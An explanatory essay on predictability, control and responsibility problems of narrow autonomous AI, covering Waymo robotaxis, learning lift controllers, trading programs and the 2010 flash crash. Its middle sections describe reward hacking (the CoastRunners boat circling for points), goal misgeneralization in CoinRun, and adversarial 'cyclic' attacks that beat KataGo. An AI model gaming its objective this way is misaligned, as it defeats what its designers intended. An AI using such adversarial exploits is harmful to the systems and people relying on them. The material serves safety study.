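# Control and Responsibility Problems of Narrow Autonomous AI Systems

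## What narrow autonomous systems are and what is claimed about them

A narrow autonomous system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does one task, or a small family of tasks, without a person directing or approving each step. The usual examples are driverless taxis, share-trading programs and weapons that select their own targets. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and lawyers have argued that such systems raise distinctive problems. They say that the makers cannot foresee what the systems will do, that the people in charge cannot always stop them in time, and that it may be unclear who should answer for the harm after an accident. A sceptic can reply that cars and nuclear plants raised much the same problems, and that engineers and courts learned to deal with them. Part of the disagreement arises because people use some words, above all "autonomy", in several senses.

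"Narrow" describes the range of a system and has no bearing on its skill. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, uses the word for systems that apply cognitive functions to specific tasks that people typically do. He mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from the bare rules of the board game Go and came to play it better than any human being. An everyday case is the spam filter in an email account, which sorts messages all day and can do nothing else. Strong AI, by contrast, is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has one at home, but it is easy to picture: a household assistant that files the tax return, teaches the children chemistry and learns to drive the car, each as well as a professional would. (General-purpose models that a company sets to a single job fit neither description neatly.)

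Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful or military uses. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser and also an ingredient of explosives. Some narrow AI is also dual-use, since the software that steers a delivery drone could steer an armed one, so it is useful to compare narrow autonomous systems with other dual-use technologies.

AI is harder to define. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave up on a general definition and adopted one he admitted was circular: machines that can perform tasks that would require intelligence if a person performed them. What people count as AI also changes. People once used chess as a measure of machine intelligence, but decided it was a poor one after a computer beat the world's best player in 1997. The definition matters little here, because the alleged problems come from machines acting on their own, whether or not anyone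 calls them intelligent.

### Three senses of autonomy

For Scherer, who borrows the definition from another legal scholar, an autonomous machine acts without direct human instruction, on information that it gathers and analyses itself. He adds that words such as "autonomy", "learning" and "experience" imply no consciousness when he applies them to machines. The definition is serviceable, but it runs together three abilities:

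- running without intervention, which means that the system goes on working while nobody attends to it;
- choosing the means to a set goal, which means that a person fixes the goal and the system selects among many possible actions;
- changing its own rules by learning in use, which means that data gathered after delivery alter how the system acts.

A thermostat has only the ability to run without intervention. Its maker gave it one rule, to switch the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. It can follow that rule for years with nobody in the house. It does not choose between actions, because each temperature has exactly one response, and its rule does not change with use.

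A lift controller that learns has all three. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes controllers of this kind, which tall office buildings already used at the time. In its hypothetical example, a tower has ninety floors and sixteen lifts, and a conference occupies floor 34 for one week. A good controller will start leaving idle lifts at that floor and stop when the conference ends. It learns to do this without an engineer's instruction, by trying alternatives, measuring the results and adjusting its own parameters, a technique known as reinforcement learning. Most software is trained before it is used, but this controller learns during use, so its trial and error happens with real passengers.

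The driverless taxi falls between the two. It chooses its route and lane and decides when to brake, but the company develops and installs the software that sets its driving rules, and the company has to correct that software when the driving is faulty. In June 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled nearly 3,900 cars after the software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

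| System | Runs without intervention | Chooses the means | Changes its own rules in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Driverless taxi | Mostly | Yes | No, the company changes them |
| Lift controller that learns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system does not have to gain these abilities in that order. A navigation app chooses the means by picking a route, while a person does all the driving.

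These distinctions matter because arguments about one ability often use examples of another. Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does depends on the machine learning while in use, so a robotaxi whose rules only the company changes is at best a poor example. Running without intervention seems to trouble people very little on its own. About a century ago lifts had human operators, and AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* recalls no outcry over responsibility when automatic controls replaced them. This is one writer's recollection, not a history of the subject, but it fits the way people treat thermostats.

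### Who can step in

Autonomous systems also differ in what people can do while the system works. A person is in the loop if she must approve each action before the system takes it. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. She is out of the loop if she neither approves the system's actions nor supervises them.

Having a person supervise an autonomous system has drawbacks, and sometimes defeats the system's purpose. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but a clinic that had such an expert would not need the program.

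A person on the loop can also have less control than the label suggests. Trading programs, as Scherer points out, execute orders on a scale of nanoseconds, so a trader who is allowed to intervene may be unable to do so before an order goes through. The three labels describe an arrangement between people and a machine, but how much control it gives people has to be checked in each case.

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) has a finer scale for cars, with six levels, which Chesterman summarises. At level zero the human driver does everything. At level one the car assists, for example with cruise control. At level two it can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level three the car monitors the road, and the driver may look away but must respond when the car alerts them. A level-four car can bring itself to a stop if nobody responds, so it needs no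 standby driver. A level-five car needs no human input.

The step from level two to level three is the delicate one, because the duty to watch the road passes from the person to the machine. In March 2018 a test car of the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Chesterman observes that the car was in theory at level two, but its driver seems to have behaved as though it were at level three. Several manufacturers have announced that they will skip level three altogether.

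Even at level four, a car drives itself only within its operating conditions, the places, times and circumstances its makers designed and tested it for. A company can narrow these conditions when something goes wrong. When Uber's test cars returned to the road eight months after the crash, they kept to 25 miles per hour and did not drive at night or in wet weather.

### Where such systems operate in 2026

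Robotaxis are the most visible case, and Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. Its service covered 15 American cities by the end of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting service, found 4,488 Waymo cars in recall filings from November, up from 3,871 in June. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March, ten times its May 2024 figure.

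Filings with the California regulator give a firmer number for that state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The same filings show that Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times between July and September, about four times per hundred rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. People don't approve each action but remain part of the operation, which is why the table above has "mostly" in the taxi's row.

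Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, by its own count. That is a lot for a new technology, but it is still small by the standards of transport. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in the same year.

The conditions in which Waymo's driverless cars operate narrowed in November 2026. On the 5th, three of the cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On the 11th, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market but continued on city streets. The repeated errors seem to have influenced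 the regulator. CBS News notes that the cars had made similar errors in May and that Waymo had already taken corrective action. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation into a rival vehicle, Tesla's Cybercab, one day after its launch in Austin.

Delivery drones are a smaller field. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that Wing, another Alphabet company, had "safely" made more than one million home deliveries. Both the figure and the word "safely" are the company's own. Automated trading is older, and Scherer already treated it as an established practice in 2016. Medical software is a mixed case, since a diagnostic program usually gives its result to a doctor, who stays in the loop.

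### Local and general loss of control

Scherer distinguishes local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for operating and supervising a system can no longer control it, from general loss, in which no human can. If a thief takes over a driverless car through its software, the loss is local because the thief can still control the car. Some writers fear a general loss from a strong AI that resists every attempt to govern it. Scherer does not ask readers to find that scenario plausible, because control problems also arise in far less extreme cases. The ordinary causes he lists are malfunctions, security breaches, flawed programming, and machines that react faster than people can. He adds that even a general loss need not endanger the public if the system's objectives match the public's, but he doubts that such a match is easy to ensure.

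His definition leaves out duration, which matters for narrow systems. While a trading program sends a burst of faulty orders, nobody anywhere can control it, but a second later its owner can switch it off. Under a strict reading of the definition, that would be a general loss of control lasting one second. The term is more useful for cases where control is never regained, and none of the control failures described so far fits that use, because each was either local or brief.

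### The three theses and the test

The claim that narrow autonomous systems raise distinctive problems is really three claims:

1. Unpredictability: the makers and operators of such a system cannot foresee, in the respects that matter for safety, what it will do once it is at work.
2. Loss of control: the people responsible for the system cannot correct or stop it in time to prevent harm.
3. Unclear responsibility: when the system causes harm, it is impossible, or at least unusually hard, to find a person who can fairly answer for it.

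All three theses have roots in Scherer's article, where he identifies autonomy, and the concerns about control and responsibility that follow from it, as what separates AI from earlier inventions. One thesis can be true of a system when another is not. A chess engine makes moves that surprise its own programmers, but, as Scherer concedes, it is still only playing chess, and nobody has lost control of it. An artillery shell follows a predictable path, but nobody can call it back after it is fired. The thesis about responsibility usually depends on the other two, since people hesitate to blame a maker who could not have foreseen the harm or an operator who could not have stopped it.

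Some objections to autonomous systems are not about predictability, control or responsibility. Chesterman separates managing practical risks from two other concerns. One is that machines should not make certain decisions at all, and the other is that public authorities lose legitimacy when they delegate their powers to algorithms. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill would still object to a perfectly predictable weapon that was under firm control and had a named officer answerable for it.

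A problem with narrow autonomous systems can be distinctive compared with other dual-use technologies or with strong AI. It is distinctive in kind if its mechanism is absent from the other technology, and distinctive in degree if the mechanism is present there but weaker. Scherer observes that an AI system may combine components from many firms whose designers never knew of one another. Cars have some 30,000 parts, often from different companies, and courts long ago worked out how to divide liability among the makers. The mechanism is therefore present in an older technology, so AI differs at most in degree. Scherer thinks it does differ, because mechanics understand how the parts of a car interact, while the code in an AI system is often secret. Learning in use is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because a dual-use product such as fertiliser does not revise its own operating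 rules after it leaves the factory.

A weakness of the test is that its answer depends on how specifically one describes the mechanism. "The operator could not stop it in time" describes both a trading program and a bursting dam, while "it completed thousands of orders before a person could read the first" describes only the program. A description is specific enough for this purpose when an engineer or a regulator could tell from it what to change.

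The conclusion may also differ between the two comparisons. Strong AI would presumably also learn in use and act fast, probably more so than any narrow system, so neither feature would distinguish narrow systems from it. A failure that comes from narrowness itself could. For example, a car that tries to pass a line of police vehicles may detect every vehicle accurately but have nothing in its software that represents why they are there.

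## Why a system built for one task can still surprise its makers

A system with only one task can still be hard to predict, because that task can contain a great many situations. A driverless taxi may meet a flood, a funeral procession or a child running out from behind a parked car. Its makers have to decide what it should do in every situation, but they cannot list them all. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between what designers intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". They trace it to three causes: the environment is complicated and keeps changing, the system itself is complicated, and the system takes over decisions that people used to make with judgement.

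This gap leads to surprising behaviour in four ways. The objective may omit part of what the makers wanted, the system may learn a rule that fails in new conditions, an opponent may choose inputs that make the system fail, or the software may change after release.

### An objective that leaves something out

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. It used reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error method as the lift controller. Most players understand that they should finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a program that scored highly would also race well.

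OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the trained boat instead stayed in an isolated lagoon, turning in a large circle and knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

Nothing malfunctioned, because training was meant to raise the score and it did. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later used the boat to explain a general difficulty with adding rewards along the way. Designers often add them because a program learns some tasks more easily that way than with a single reward at the end. But these extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they meet a mathematical condition. Roughly, the condition requires the boat to lose, on leaving a place, whatever it gained by reaching it, so that going in a full circle earns nothing.

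OpenAI suggested several remedies, including letting the program imitate human players and having people rate its attempts, but warned that these could fail too. Training on human ratings has since become common, although a score built from ratings is still a stand-in for what people want. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute would have noticed the problem, but an omission that matters only in rare situations is much harder to notice.

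### A learned rule that fits only the training conditions

A system can learn the wrong thing even when its objective is right. In the simple video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a program 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later moved the coin, the program would miss it and run on to the end.

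"Get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same points in training, so training could not separate them. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralization. The program can still get past the enemies in the new levels, but it uses that skill for the wrong goal. A careful reader of the scoring rules could have predicted the circling boat in CoastRunners but not the CoinRun fault, and the program would have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place.

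More varied training helps. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the fault became rarer as they placed the coin at random more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported a replication in which spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to cope with coins anywhere. The remedy was easy to apply, but it worked because the researchers already knew which feature to vary. The designers of a driverless taxi have no list of the features of a city that they would need to vary.

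A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reported a training method under which a program pursued the coin correctly, although it had been rewarded only for coins at the right-hand end. The program kept learning in the altered levels, without any information about rewards there. A car that needed the same further learning would do it on the road, in real traffic. All these experiments predate 2025 and use small programs in a simple game. They show that the mechanism exists but do not estimate how often it occurs in a robotaxi of 2026.

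### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Unfamiliar conditions usually turn up by chance, but an opponent can look for them. Spammers do this when they reword a message until it gets through the filter.

The best-known experiment tested KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. Such programs learn largely by playing against themselves, which makes them strong against opponents who play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

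The main version is called the cyclic attack. KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker surrounds and captures before KataGo responds to the danger.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions. Against the version of December 2023, the researchers took an existing attacker, trained it further and won 65% of games. Another attacker used a different trick and induced KataGo to give away two stones. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks. The researchers then trained yet another attacker, which beat the version of May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo performed 65,536 search steps before each move. (The 65% result was against 4,096 steps.)

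The repairs helped somewhat, since the attacks' win rate fell and the range of workable attacks may have narrowed. But KataGo, though superhuman, still lost more than half its games to one trick, so the weakness remained. The newest version the researchers tested is from May 2024, and a 2026 version could do better or worse.

The experiments show that a highly skilled player can be far from robust. People measure a player's skill by its results against ordinary opponents, who mostly play sensible moves, whereas robustness depends on the worst position an opponent can bring about. KataGo presumably met few dangerous rings in training, so training did little to correct its handling of them, and its excellent record against ordinary opponents did not reveal the problem.

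How much this matters for other narrow systems depends on whether they have opponents. Spam filters and weapons do, while self-driving taxis mostly don't, although a few people may try to confuse them. The attackers in these experiments also had a great advantage, because they could practise against KataGo as often as they liked. An enemy would rarely get that chance with a weapon, but might not need it, since the original attack worked on programs the attacker had never practised against.

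### Changes after release

Makers test a lift controller before delivery, but if it adjusts its own parameters every day, the building may be using an untested version by the end of the week. Suppose that during a conference on floor 34 it learns to keep six lifts waiting there, and people on floor 80 begin to wait ten minutes. No earlier test could have shown this, because the data that produced the behaviour did not exist yet. Burton and colleagues make the general point that a system that adapts to its users as their intentions change introduces risks its designers could not foresee.

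A robotaxi company faces a milder form of the same problem whenever it updates its cars' software, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. The company can at least test each version before releasing it, whereas a controller that learns in use keeps changing without a pause for testing unless its makers build one in.

### How many miles it takes to know

A maker who cannot foresee every situation can still measure how often things go wrong. Insurers can predict how many houses in a country will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a robotaxi company might predict the number of injuries per million miles without knowing which car will hurt somebody or on which street.

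Failures can also be described at an intermediate level, by kind, such as driving through floods or past school buses. This level matters most to engineers because they can fix a kind of failure once they know about it. Engineers cannot tell from a good average which kinds remain.

Even the average is hard to establish when the event is rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose that a fleet's true death rate is F per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, that chance must be no more than 1 − C. For very small F, the number of miles comes out as

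n = −ln(1 − C) / F

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Dividing by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of showing that it is below a limit, requires about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formulas to their rates for human drivers, always at 95% confidence.

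| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show that the car is no worse | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A company can therefore learn a good deal about injuries long before it knows much about deaths. Measuring a car's safety takes longer when the car is safer. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for a fleet whose software keeps changing.

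Waiting for proof of safety is also risky. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that driverless cars might improve faster, and save more lives overall, if they go on the road before they are as safe as the average driver. But it adds that the public reaction to an early crash could stop the industry.

### Waymo's averages

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At more than four million miles a week, it will have passed 275 million in early July.

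This does not mean Waymo has passed RAND's test for deaths, because the threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The threshold is also based on the human death rate on all American roads, including freeways, while Waymo's statistics cover city streets. In 271 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

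The evidence on injuries is much better. According to Waymo figures reported by El Español, the company's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% rarer. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and estimated that human drivers would have had about 404.

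These are Waymo's own numbers, and they depend on how it estimates what human drivers would have done. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and the cities have little snow. In data to March 2026, the reduction in injury crashes ranged from 62% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. In June, Waymo (2026) published a comment by Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who thought the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions.

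The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. According to Clubic, those miles were driven from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Texas, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

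Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections. Some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the ordinary mix of old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This may explain Waymo's lower crash rate, but it does not disprove it. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, considers current data collection too poor to monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that overall safety figures can be used as publicity and to play down unusual failures. Waymo's record with school buses partly supports his view.

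### The stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and letting children on or off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a fault that it explained in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

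Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This rule had not been known to make cars drive past school buses they were waiting for. Then a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way. The software prioritized clearing the way over staying still, so the car drove past the bus.

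Each instruction makes sense by itself. A good driver keeps out of the way of buses and also waits for children to cross. The software lacked a rule that waiting for children always takes priority when a school bus has its stop arm out. The fault therefore came from an incomplete objective combined with a change made after release. Better cameras would not have prevented it, because the cars had detected the buses and had begun to stop.

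Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations from the fault and no collisions. It filed a formal recall in December.

The violations continued. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. At least four of the Austin cases came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

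The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case from 12 January in which an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent its remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

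The board has not yet determined the cause. By its account, though, this violation differed from those in the recall report because a person gave a wrong answer before the car proceeded, so fixing one cause of violations does not remove the others.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency has not concluded that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. If that is right, later changes may have worked, but the claim comes only from Waymo.

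Human drivers also commit many school bus violations, more than 10,000 a year in Austin according to Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer. He told CBS News that Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week and handle them better than people do. He may be right, but checking this would require the number of violations per encounter for both groups, and NHTSA keeps its total count confidential.

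None of this shows up in the injury figures, because no car hit anyone. A fault that slightly raises the chance of killing a child can last for many millions of miles without noticeably changing the average injury rate. This doesn't settle whether a court would call such a fault foreseeable.

### Are narrow systems more predictable than people?

One can argue that people are less predictable than narrow systems. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction to 10% and tiredness to 2.5%. Pedestrians cannot tell whether the next driver is drunk, a risk that robotaxis do not pose. Engineers can also test a narrow system before release, limit where it operates and prove some of its properties mathematically.

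Testing works well against common failures. It works less well against rare ones, as the calculations in the table show. It can also miss unforeseen failures, as in CoinRun, where tests reveal the fault only if somebody thinks of moving the coin. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test-driving, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

Limiting the operating conditions is probably the most useful remedy, and narrowness is an advantage here, because a taxi that never drives in snow does not need to be safe in snow. Burton and colleagues describe how level-four cars usually keep to city areas with very detailed maps and plenty of test data. These limits also make the cars less useful.

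The makers still have to know which conditions to exclude. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of such floods, and in May it was still working on a final repair. The recall covered 3,791 cars and software dating back to March 2022. The operating conditions had therefore included this danger for four years, and Waymo excluded it only after a car had driven into a flood.

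Conditions can also change around a car that is already on the road. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). It is a further problem that so many cars failed together, and the same problem has occurred on a larger scale with automated trading in market crashes.

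Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification. Engineers might prove that a lift controller can never open the doors between floors, whatever it learns about passengers. Such a proof covers every situation within its assumptions, including those nobody has tested.

But a proof that a system meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right. Someone could prove that the CoastRunners boat gets the highest possible score, and the boat would still go round in circles. Learned perception raises another difficulty, because nobody knows how to define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. Burton and colleagues give the example of software that assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person could not tell the two frames apart. They argue that designers who use machine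 learning do not have to write out every rule, but must then show that the learned behaviour matches what they wanted.

A more modest use is to put a few simple, provable rules around a learned system. A rule that the car must never move while a school bus has its stop arm out would have prevented the August 2025 fault whenever the car recognised the arm. It might not have helped in January, when the car had to send a query to find out whether the signals were active.

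The reply is therefore right about averages. A pedestrian in one of the five cities has good reason to expect less harm from a Waymo than from a human driver, since El Español reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The reply is less convincing about kinds of failure. Bus drivers know that people in a hurry sometimes squeeze past, so they can watch for a car that does not slow down, but they have less reason to watch one that has already stopped. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop.

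Once engineers understand a failure, they can correct a fleet of self-driving cars more easily than a population of human drivers. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain that many people. But an earlier update had introduced the school-bus fault into the same cars.

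## How errors spread when automated systems are fast and connected

When the power failed in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped in many places at once, apparently because they all ran the same software and encountered dead traffic lights. The cars shared a fault rather than passing it from one to another. Among trading programs, faults spread easily because each program reacts to prices that the others have just changed, so an error at one firm can affect hundreds of others before anyone notices it.

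The best-known theory of such accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow calls an accident "normal", even if it is rare, when the structure of the system makes it bound to happen eventually, however careful the staff are.

### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory has two conditions. First, the parts of the system interact in complex ways, so operators cannot see directly what is happening inside and have to infer it from how the whole system behaves. Second, the parts are tightly coupled, with "no slack or buffer or give" between them (Perrow, quoted in Maas 2018, *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*).

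When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators do not know what has gone wrong and have no time to find out. A rail journey with four five-minute changes is tightly coupled but simple, so one late train disrupts the rest of the journey, but the cause is obvious. A tax office can be complex but loosely coupled. A form may get lost between departments in a way nobody understands, but staff have weeks to look for it.

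Maas, a legal scholar, argues that many applications of narrow AI meet both conditions. Even the makers of a neural network cannot fully see how it reaches its results. Ordinary software also has bugs, about 15 to 50 per thousand lines according to the estimates he cites. Operators may get few warnings, because it is unclear what a near miss would look like in such a system. On coupling, many applications operate in networks or compete with rival systems, where speed is an advantage, and a person supervising them may be too slow to stop an error. Commercial pressure adds to the risk, because a team with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a firm may keep quiet about an incident for fear of revealing how its system works.

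He thinks it plausible that many AI applications are more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He infers this from the systems' features and doesn't compare accident rates.

Maas allows two exceptions. The first is for decisions that people carry out slowly. A program that advises judges on sentences may be biased, but courts take time to act on its advice, so people have a chance to spot errors or test the output for bias, and human approval can be a real safeguard. The second is for fields such as health care and transport, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and even rivals have reason to share lessons. Neither exception applies on a battlefield, where Maas fears that opposing systems could escalate a conflict by accident. Share trading also mostly falls outside both exceptions because it is fast and competitive.

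His most awkward point for engineers is that a safety device can itself cause an accident. Monitors, automatic shutdowns and tripwires are additional parts, which can fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody planned. But additional parts can also make a system safer, as fuses do in houses. Whether a safeguard helps depends on what else it sets off, and the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 contains examples of both outcomes.

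### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon American share indices, already down for the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their staffs published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), in September. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces its executive summary, which describes the crash almost second by second.

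The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about European debt had unsettled the markets all day, and buy orders in the E-Mini market had shrunk by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, which many firms used, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

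The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made another very large sale within the previous year, entering some orders by hand and using programs that took price and time into account. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas this time the same number took 20 minutes.

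The rule worked badly because it treated heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared.

Something like this began at 2:41, when high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long, started selling about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 contracts they had accumulated. Volume rose, the selling program sped up, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended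 up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The selling program kept selling until about 2:51, even as the price rose, so its orders alone cannot explain the earlier fall. They drove the price down when there were too few buyers to absorb them.

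Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically when prices fell suddenly. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong and whether the exchanges would cancel trades, which could leave a firm holding shares it thought it had sold. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume, and many others stopped trading.

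With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were filled at one cent a share. Firms had posted those one-cent offers only because they were required to quote a price at all times. Other shares sold for $100,000 each. By 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels.

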